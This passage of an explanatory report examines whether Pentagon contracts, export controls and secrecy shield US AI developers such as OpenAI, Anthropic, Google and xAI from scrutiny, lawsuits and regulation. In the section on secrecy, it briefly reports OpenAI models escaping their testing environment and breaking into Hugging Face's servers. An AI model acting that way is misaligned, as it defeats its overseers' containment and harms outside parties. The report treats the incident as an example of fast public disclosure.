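# Whether national-security ties shield AI developers from criticism and accountability

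## What ties link AI developers to the military, and what would count as a shield?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading ones in the United States are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), and xAI (Grok), which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. They sell their models mostly to businesses and consumers, but in 2025 all four also signed contracts with the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since that September). Officials in Washington now treat the best models as technology to keep out of foreign hands.

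Arms makers have long faced the criticism that their usefulness to the state protects them. Critics now say the same of AI developers, arguing that a company the armed forces rely on will be harder to sue, regulate, boycott or shame. Whether they are right depends on what the ties are and what counts as protection.

### Contracts, export controls and computing power

The contracts are the most visible tie. On 14 July 2025, the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported at the time that the Pentagon had not specified which missions the work would support. In September 2026, the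 news site The Intercept published contract papers that it had sued to get. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from warfighting to logistics, and that these prototypes became the basis of the tools the Department now runs on its classified networks.

Claude was on those networks first. The military used it in the January 2026 attack on Venezuela and to identify targets in the February strikes on Iran, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. On 1 May 2026, the War Department announced agreements for classified work with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*,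 gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and lists no prices. Google's deal allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. This is an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use the model for every purpose it considers legal, whatever the developer's own usage policy says.

Three of the original four companies are included in the Pentagon's deals, but Anthropic is not. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, attributed its absence to a dispute over safety restrictions on military use, in which the government had designated the company a supply-chain risk (a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems). In September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to let one designation stand, although a judge in California had found that the Pentagon acted illegally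 in a parallel case (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Export-control status is a more unusual tie because the government imposes it without needing the company's agreement. Under export controls, a company needs a government licence to send sensitive goods or know-how abroad. The controls also cover a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the exporting country, so they can apply to a company's own staff. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to Congress's audit office, the GAO, requires licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that are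 needed to run a model. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, though the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that it remained legally in effect.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new steps in the order. Officials treated a model itself as controlled technology, where earlier rules had covered only weights or source code. They also treated remote access as an export, contrary to three advisory opinions that Commerce's export bureau had issued between 2009 and 2014. Commerce withdrew the order in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News'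 *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had by then agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. If Commerce keeps to the same reading of the law, it could issue a similar order to any developer with a comparable model.

State help with computing power is the least documented tie. Training and running AI models takes enormous data centres, which the government can make easier to build or cheaper to use. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to look for sites on federal land, including military bases. In an announcement the same month, the CDAO promised to use "whole-of-government buying power" for computing resources but gave no figures. The dispute over gas turbines at xAI's data centres near Memphis has raised the harder question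 of whether the military's need for computing power can also excuse a company from local rules. The Department, in turn, has bought cloud computing since 2022 from Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon under a contract worth up to $9 billion, according to Toh and Ayoub.

### What the contracts are worth to the developers

The Pentagon's July 2025 awards are a small share of revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They run for two years, so each brings in at most about $100 million a year (Bowden, 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*). That is about a quarter of one per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which was about to pass $40 billion in August 2026 (Semafor, 2026, *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion*, citing Bloomberg). Anthropic's had already passed $47 billion (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*),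 so its share would be about a fifth of one per cent if it could still draw the full amount. Both revenue figures are run rates, meaning a recent stretch of sales scaled up to a year, and the shares were a good deal larger in July 2025 because both companies were much smaller. The research firm Sacra gives a looser limit, reporting that no single customer, including the government, made up more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Google's parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so its share is even smaller.

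xAI is harder to place. SpaceX had revenue of about $18.7 billion in 2025, with xAI and the social network X counted in, and one-fifth of it came from US government agencies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). A fifth is roughly $3.7 billion, so an AI contract worth at most $100 million a year can explain very little of it. The rest of the company does the heavy government business, and xAI joined it by merger. Taken alone, the unit that holds xAI and X brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, a figure from Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), and the July 2025 award could be around 3% of that unit's sales.

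These shares leave out the classified agreements of 2026 and sales through middlemen. Those sales matter here because the military got Claude through the systems of Palantir, a data analytics company, and Amazon. Even so, OpenAI depends far less on the Department than a traditional supplier like Lockheed Martin does. Toh and Ayoub put Lockheed's contract revenue from the Department at $76 billion in fiscal year 2025, while OpenAI could lose its 2025 contract with little effect on its finances. So if the tie protects OpenAI, the money is probably not the reason.

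### Four places where accountability can fail

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave what has become a standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a body he calls a "forum". The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is stricter than everyday usage. A company that voluntarily publishes a safety report is being open, but nobody can make it answer follow-up questions. A newspaper can question and judge the company, but the company doesn't have to reply. A court can meet the full definition, but only if somebody brings a case and has the evidence.

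In practice this comes down to a sequence, with one step at the end that Bovens leaves out of the definition:

1. Outsiders obtain information about what the developer did.
2. A body with some authority hears the complaint.
3. That body can impose a cost.
4. The developer changes its conduct.

A military tie could interfere with accountability at any stage. Classification can keep facts from journalists and plaintiffs. A judge can dismiss even a strong case because the evidence is secret. An agency can find wrongdoing and still be lenient with a supplier it cannot replace. A developer can pay a fine and continue the conduct it was fined for because its military customer wants it. Failure at one stage is enough to prevent accountability, so vigorous public debate about a company doesn't prove that anyone can hold it to account.

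A tie counts as a shield if it makes any of these steps weaker than it would be for a similar developer without the tie. The comparison is needed because many complaints against technology companies fail for reasons unrelated to the armed forces.

### Three rival answers

Campaigners and civil-liberties researchers mostly argue that the ties do shield developers. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* accuses governments of using national security law to evade scrutiny and calls for clear, transparent contracts. It also raises the suspicion that cloud companies hoped to avoid questions about war crimes by not really knowing how customers used their services. Toh and Ayoub argue that military AI has developed with so little transparency that neither the public nor Congress can examine it properly, and that even basic facts about which systems the Pentagon is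 adopting, and whether they work, often stay hidden. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has argued for years that talk of an AI race with China gives the industry an argument against regulation.

If they are right, less information should become public as work moves onto classified networks, lawsuits should end early, and penalties should be lightest for the firms that the military needs most. But the Brennan Center's evidence concerns military programmes. A targeting tool may well escape scrutiny without its maker being treated more leniently when a family sues over a consumer chatbot. The broader claim needs separate evidence that protection extends from a firm's secret work to its ordinary business.

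Many people who sell to the Pentagon would be baffled by this picture, because they complain that the government supervises them too much. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. On this second view, a contract adds scrutiny by subjecting the company to oversight from auditors, procurement law and congressional committees that a firm selling only to consumers would not face. If so, a supplier would have to disclose more than its rivals do, and public bodies would catch more of its misconduct.

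There is some truth to this. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ten questions about the May agreements, including a request for the full text of all eight. But she also complained that, despite an earlier request, the Department had provided no details beyond the phrase about lawful use. Procurement law has also become looser. The Truth in Negotiations Act requires some contractors to certify their costs. According to Toh and Ayoub, Congress raised the Act's threshold from $100,000 per contract in 1962 to $10 million in 2025 and exempted firms that do not typically do business with the military, a description that fits AI developers fairly well. The Department can also buy prototypes through an "other transaction agreement", a contract form outside most ordinary procurement rules. The newcomers may therefore avoid much of the scrutiny that Sankar complains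 of.

The third answer is that the ties move control of the developer from the public to the government. Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2026 made this view popular. As Axios noted in *Scoop* (2026), in June the company was on a Pentagon blacklist as too dangerous for the government's own use and, at the same time, under a licensing regime as too dangerous for foreigners. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, told investors to take into account a government willing to shut off a flagship product overnight. On this view, officials can quickly impose severe consequences on a developer, but they do so for the government's reasons and without much of a hearing. The export order fits, since Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic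 had to answer to a forum, in Bovens's sense, but the public had no part in it.

Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that AI suppliers hold power over the military, which largely rents its AI and has limited capacity to oversee it. The Department announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, but in October Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether it had an adequate replacement. A government has much more motive to protect a supplier it depends on than one it can dismiss at will, so the extent of the military's dependence bears on whether military ties shield developers.

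Secrecy alone cannot settle whether national-security ties shield AI developers, because outsiders would know little about classified work under any of these views. The views differ on whether suppliers escape punishment, face more of it from courts, auditors and Congress, or face it from the executive branch, mainly for disobedience.

### The missing comparison

The natural test would compare how two similar developers, one with military ties and one without, are treated after doing the same thing wrong. A similar developer without ties is hard to find. The Department signed up all four leading American companies in one announcement. Executives from Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, which were not among the four, took commissions in the Army Reserve in 2025 alongside counterparts from OpenAI and Palantir. Chinese and European developers are subject to different courts. Anthropic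 looks like the best candidate since its exclusion, but it lost its tie in a political feud, which would affect how officials treat it in any case. It also has an indirect link to the military, because it has agreed to pay SpaceX, a Pentagon supplier, $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios.

Firm size also makes the effect of military ties hard to isolate. The Department picks large and capable firms, which have the lawyers, lobbyists and loyal users to withstand criticism with or without those ties. xAI's award in July 2025 shows how hard a single case is to interpret, because its facts fit almost any account of the ties. Albon noted that Grok had recently produced many racist and antisemitic comments, in one instance calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI still got its contract. The contract came after the scandal, so it can hardly have shielded xAI from the first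 wave of criticism, though the award itself could be read as immunity. None of the other three winners had a comparable scandal, and President Trump had been threatening to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies.

If national-security ties shield developers by keeping information secret, they also prevent complaints, so a lack of complaints could mean either good conduct or complete concealment. It may also be too early to see serious lawsuits, which take years, because the AI contracts date only from 2025.

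Only second-best comparisons are available. Researchers can compare the same developer before and after it gains or loses a military tie, or compare how a military supplier and an ordinary company are treated for the same offence. Traditional military contractors provide far more evidence, including decades of court rulings and penalties. But unlike AI developers, they depend on the Department for their income, so findings about Lockheed may not apply to OpenAI.

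## What do secrecy and export controls keep outsiders from learning?

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives everyone the right to request records from US federal agencies, including military contracts with companies such as OpenAI and Google. An agency normally has 20 working days to answer and must release whatever the Act's nine exemptions do not protect. Because the Act applies only to agencies, a reporter can use it to request OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon but not its contract with a bank.

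A military customer exposes a developer to a kind of scrutiny that a corporate customer does not. Civilian agencies are a better comparison. Their contracts come under the same Act but seldom contain classified material, so military AI work is much harder for outsiders to examine than civilian agency work.

### How a request for an AI contract proceeds

Finding the office that handles a records request can take work. The journalist Joseph Cox first tried the Navy for the contract papers for a military award to Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models. The Navy sent him to the Defense Secretary's office, where he filed the request *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064*. An answer was due on 7 January 2025, and the estimated completion date was 23 April.

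Once an office has the contract, officials review it line by line. The first exemption lets them withhold properly classified information. Even if the project is secret, the agency must release any part of the contract that it can reasonably separate from the rest, so requesters often get blacked-out pages instead of a flat refusal. They can ask a judge to review the deletions, but judges rarely overrule officials on what would harm national security.

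Developers can also try to block disclosure themselves. Another Freedom of Information Act exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. An agency generally has to notify a company before releasing its business information, and the company can object or sue to stop the release. Until 2019, most courts asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, and a company can now usually win by showing that it keeps the information private and that the government promised to do the same. AI developers routinely keep a great deal of information private, so they should be able to show this easily.

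Prototype deals have extra protection from disclosure. The Department of Defense described OpenAI's 2025 award as an other transaction agreement in its contract notice. Under section 4021 of Title 10 of the US Code, nobody can use FOIA for five years to compel release of a company's proposal for such a deal, or of business plans and technical information it submitted in confidence. The rule doesn't cover the signed agreement, but the proposal is a likely place for a company to describe what its model can do. AI also changes a lot in five years; OpenAI's best model five years before the award was GPT-3.

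Agencies can withhold a lot of information even about unclassified work. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid $109,490 to Ask Sage, a company that supplies generative AI to the military. When reporters requested documents about the contract, the laboratory sent page after page of blacked-out text and withheld even the purpose of the research, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*.

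A requester who receives no records, or no useful ones, can sue. A judge can then set a timetable for release and make the agency justify each deletion, but suing takes lawyers and time. In April 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for records on how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, uses AI. The ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) asked only for the timely release that FOIA already requires. A later notice in the litigation newsletter Mealey's reported that the parties to two suits over AI at the Department and the NSA were still filing status reports.

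### What The Intercept got by suing

The fullest test of this process so far is The Intercept's suit over the July 2025 awards, in which a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology assisted the news site. The suit produced over 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, and The Intercept published its findings on 8 September 2026, almost fourteen months after the Department announced the awards. By then, OpenAI's agreement for classified networks was more than six months old, and until the suit the public had little information about it beyond the company's own account. In March, The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI had released only snippets of the agreement's wording, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, described stricter terms that the company had since added.

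The pages made the companies' relationship with the Department look much closer than the official announcement had. The CDAO had spoken of adopting advanced AI for national-security missions. Biddle could report from the contracts that the companies could receive briefings on military operations and threats, and in return would advise the Department on its AI strategy. An amendment of 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI's engineers to work inside the military, including at the commands that run operations.

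The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future AI models for the Department. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that relying on companies to report the dangers of their own products was a conflict of interest. She has a point, because an agency that learns about a product mainly from its supplier is poorly placed to question that supplier and hold it accountable. However, the contracts do not show that the Department relies only on the companies for advice.

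The most disputed phrase in the documents is "minimal refusal rates". Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, so a customer asking for minimal refusals is asking for fewer of the developer's own limits. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the phrase in an updated OpenAI contract labelled P00003. A separate document signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI says that the Department proposed the clause in a draft, that the company rejected it, and that the final contract does not contain it.

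The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later told The Intercept to disregard that. A Pentagon official then suggested there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract. OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause, so it is safe to say that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses. Whether OpenAI agreed to supply one will remain unclear unless the signed contract is published.

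As the project grew, the Department added items to what it was buying, and the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The government also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The released xAI and Google papers have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so OpenAI may not be the only company that negotiated one.

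Even a complete contract would not show how the military uses the model. Outsiders can test what the public version of ChatGPT refuses to do, but they cannot test a version installed on a classified network. The developer may not know much more. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. If that is true, secrecy has left the company unable to explain any part its tools played in the strike.

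Congress knows little more than outsiders do. In her July letter, Warren had to ask whether the eight companies in the May agreements had accepted the same terms. She also asked that the answers be unclassified as far as possible, so that legislators could use them.

The public learned far more in six weeks about a failed civilian test at OpenAI than it had learned in a year about the military contracts. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations it had invited in, had published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites this as proof that fast and detailed disclosure is possible. The comparison is a little generous to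 OpenAI, which could hardly have kept quiet about an incident with an outside victim.

### Which secrets are worth keeping?

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. An enemy could plant false material if it knew what intelligence a model was summarising, or exploit gaps in the model's safeguards if it knew which requests the model refused. Companies may also withhold their best technology from the armed forces if rivals can later read their technical proposals. But these are not reasons to keep the public from seeing a clause on oversight or knowing whether a contract forbids domestic surveillance.

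Secrecy is even harder to justify for the rules officials use to judge AI models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing the most capable models before release. In August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the scheme was ready but would not say what was in it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said the government was not therefore obliged to "broadcast" it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It said it wanted only the procedure, the participants and the criteria for giving anyone early access, not the classified benchmarks.

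Protect Democracy is a plaintiff arguing its own side, but a source friendlier to the government gives a similar account. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei likened this to a secret regulatory regime, although he approved of the government's handling overall. If an agency finds a serious fault in a model and the developer quietly fixes it, the public may be safer, but it never learns that the fault existed or whether the developer should have caught it.

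### What export controls cover

Export controls may also forbid a developer to show its model to people who want to examine it. The US Commerce Department has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed the performance limits more than once. The same rules cover the technical know-how for designing and making such chips. Separate State Department rules cover technical data about weapons, which could include a model that a company has adapted for a weapon.

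The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights for anyone to download. The Commerce Department has not enforced the rule since May 2025, so developers have in practice faced no general licence requirement for model weights.

These limits do not affect most critics of AI developers. A journalist does not need chips or weights to report on a chatbot. Export rules exempt information that a company publishes to everyone, so they do not justify withholding a safety report once the company has decided that its contents can be released. The limits are more likely to affect a close technical audit, because the auditor may have to inspect the model's weights or unpublished details of how it works. If the law controls that material, sharing it with a foreign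 auditor in California is a deemed export and can need a licence, just as sending it abroad would. Permanent US residents do not count as foreign for this purpose, but researchers on work visas do.

### Does the law stop a developer from showing its model to foreigners?

For 18 days in 2026, while the Commerce Department's June order was in force, Anthropic could not lawfully let a foreign researcher, auditor or journalist prompt Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence, even inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned that the order could also cover indirect use, such as when a company's internal software passes a foreign employee's request to the model.

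The order covered people whose job was to find faults in the models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). After 12 June, its British staff could not have repeated those tests without a licence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered foreign employees of US companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. American researchers lost access too when Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, although a few organisations kept an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*.

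Outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified, and Anthropic complained that it could not either. It said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described a way around Fable's safeguards, but only verbally. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and said that other public models could do the same things. These are the company's claims about its own product, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. Legion, a start-up, filed court proceedings on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, SC Media UK reported. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted in the same report, noted that export rules for goods like semiconductors generally set out the restrictions in advance, which gives businesses time to plan.

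Events since the Commerce Department lifted the controls are harder to interpret. Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release tests of its next model, Mythos 5.1, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have the model either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. None of these reports mentions an export order that would have required the exclusion.

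One possible explanation is the government's review scheme. Trump's order of 2 June called for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before anyone else received it. A developer that followed this strictly would have to keep out every independent tester, American or foreign, for that period. But the government has not published the final terms or the list of participants, so the link to Mythos 5.1 is conjecture. Anthropic may instead have been cautious after June or had commercial reasons.

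It is also conjecture that developers use export controls as a pretext for keeping out auditors they dislike, though they could. Since the June restrictions, a company can plausibly tell a foreign auditor that access is legally risky, and the auditor cannot easily check whether the company's lawyers believe that. The reported cases involve government testing bodies rather than journalists or hostile critics. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said the restrictions had unsettled his counterparts elsewhere, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). Delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before anything similar happened again.

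China's approach to remote use is narrower, at least on paper. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A foreign researcher could therefore keep using a Chinese model remotely even if their university could not install it on its own computers, whereas the June order against Anthropic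 would have stopped both kinds of access.

### The dispute over cryptography research

The strongest argument for keeping AI developers' work secret comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing its results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use.

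Publication let other experts check Anthropic's results, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but a human expert often still has to check that the theorem is the right one. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Green was optimistic about AI code-breaking in general. The world is replacing its old encryption with newer kinds, and he could think of no better time to find out which of these are weak.

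By then the government was already talking privately with the companies. VandeHei dates the talks to the summer and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials of much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

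Accounts differ on what the companies did next. In *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, Wheatley (2026) relays reports that Anthropic stopped in October and that Google and OpenAI followed in November. He also writes that the order to halt came only in the week before his article, which is hard to reconcile with those dates unless informal requests came first. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had paused. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement that did not announce a pause. They said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, that these posed no immediate threat, and that the newer quantum-resistant standards were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks.

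According to Wheatley's summary of a Reuters report, two people familiar with the NSA's plans said it wants researchers at private companies to hold security clearances before they continue this work. The agency also wants to see any new AI-enabled code-breaking discovery first.

There are good reasons for the NSA's caution. Security researchers routinely give a software maker time to repair a flaw before they publish it, and replacing the encryption used by banks, browsers and governments takes much longer than repairing a program. Anyone who stole the details in the meantime could read private communications. The government did not keep the danger itself secret. In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to newer encryption and issued guidelines for doing so. Even a disclosure without technical details was damaging, with bitcoin losing more than 20% of its value, according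 to Wheatley.

Critics object that secrecy may not work here. Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on cryptography, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can count on such discoveries staying within one country or a handful of companies. If she is right, a pause mostly delays the people who would build defences. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. One source described Anthropic's researchers as extremely frustrated by the pause.

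A clearance rule would also shut out many of the people best able to check the work. The companies employ researchers from around the world, and the experts who spoke to Reuters expected foreign staff to lose access even to their own research. It is unclear whether the NSA could enforce such a rule on theoretical science. In 1996 the mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded a federal judge in California that the First Amendment protects encryption source code as speech, so an attempt to stop people publishing mathematics would probably end up in court.

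The NSA has its own interest in the outcome because it gathers intelligence as well as protecting American systems, and a weakness unknown to outsiders is useful for spying. Soghoian complained that outsiders cannot tell which of these two jobs is driving a decision. Outside cryptographers could test the HAWK attack in July, but they cannot test Anthropic and OpenAI's assurance that there is no immediate threat, because the companies have withheld the findings needed to do so.

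## Are military suppliers protected from lawsuits and regulation?

American law gives military suppliers no general immunity. People injured by a supplier's product can normally sue under state tort law, the rules on compensation for harm. Suppliers have four narrower protections, which apply when the government chose the design, ordered the work, was fighting a war, or declares the evidence secret. Judges created all four, and in 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed two of them. Congress can also grant immunity, as it did for telephone companies in 2008.

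### When the government chose the design

The best-known protection is the government contractor defence, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and other equipment obstructed its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

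By five votes to four, the justices decided that federal law can override state law in such a case. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not for policy judgements such as how far to trade a helicopter's safety against its usefulness in combat. If plaintiffs could sue the manufacturer over the same judgement, the majority reasoned, manufacturers would raise their prices and the government would end up paying anyway. A supplier therefore escapes liability for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

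1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Without the duty to warn, a supplier would do best to keep quiet about risks, because it might lose the contract by disclosing them. A jury normally decides whether the supplier met the conditions.

The majority also limited the defence. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outwards, the government has no real interest in that feature, and an injured marine can still sue. Similarly, if a contract for an air conditioner specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer must still follow state safety rules. Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that contractors had lobbied Congress for such a defence and failed to get it.

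### A general-purpose model and a wrongful strike

Suppose the military licenses the same general-purpose model that a developer sells to businesses, and runs it on a classified network. The model summarises intelligence reports and wrongly describes a clinic as an arms depot. An officer approves a strike on the clinic, and patients die. A survivor sues the developer in an American court for negligent design.

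The developer probably could not show that the government approved precise specifications. A contract might ask for a model that summarises documents, but it is unlikely to say how the model should weigh conflicting reports. *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, by Baker Donelson lawyers Koesters and Lemons, points out that specifications for AI systems tend to describe functions rather than technical details. In that respect, the model resembles the air conditioner more than Boyle's escape hatch.

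The answer could change if the Department had ordered the feature that caused the harm. Suppose OpenAI's signed contract did contain the disputed request for "minimal refusal rates", and the military's version carried out a prompt that the commercial version would have refused. OpenAI could then argue that the Department had chosen that risk, although "minimal" may be too vague to count as a precise specification. In general, a developer that builds what the Pentagon asks for has a better defence than one that sells its standard product.

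Conformity is also harder to judge for a model than for a hatch, which either matches the drawing or doesn't. If the contract required 95% accuracy and the model scored 97% in tests, the fatal summary might be one of the errors the government had agreed to tolerate, and the developer would have a decent argument that the model conformed. If the contract gave no accuracy figure, there would be no standard to measure the model against.

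Koesters and Lemons note that the developer typically understands how its system fails better than the government does. A general warning that models make things up might not be enough if the developer's own tests had shown that its model confused medical and military buildings. But to be protected, a supplier needs to disclose only the dangers it knew about, not those it should have discovered, so a developer that tests less has less to disclose.

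If the developer did not qualify for the defence, the survivor would still have to prove that the design was negligent and that it caused the deaths, even though an officer made the final decision. Koesters and Lemons expect a lot of litigation over how *Boyle* applies to AI.

### Following government orders

A contractor can also escape liability by showing that it did what the government lawfully told it to do. This rule comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), in which a company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government washed away about 95 acres of a family's farm. The company was not liable because the government had the power to authorise the work and the company had stayed within its instructions. Some contractors call this "derivative sovereign immunity", which implies that they share the government's own immunity.

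In February 2026, in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that *Yearsley* gives contractors a defence to liability, not immunity from suit. GEO runs a detention centre in Colorado for the immigration authorities. A detainee sued in 2014 on behalf of people held there, who had to clean the common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and who earned $1 a day for other work. The trial judge found that nothing in GEO's contract required it to adopt these rules. GEO tried to appeal immediately, and all nine justices agreed that it could not. Under the majority's reading, a contractor that loses on this defence has to wait until the trial court has finished before it can appeal.

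This procedural change matters because an early appeal can delay a case for years. The GEO case was more than eleven years old when the justices ruled, and the detainees still had not had a trial. Sacilotto, Walsh and Obermeier (2026) write in *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* that contractors will have to budget for more litigation, and they ask whether the reasoning extends to *Boyle*. The *Yearsley* defence is of little use to the developer in the clinic example unless the military told it to make the model behave as it did.

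### Claims arising from combat

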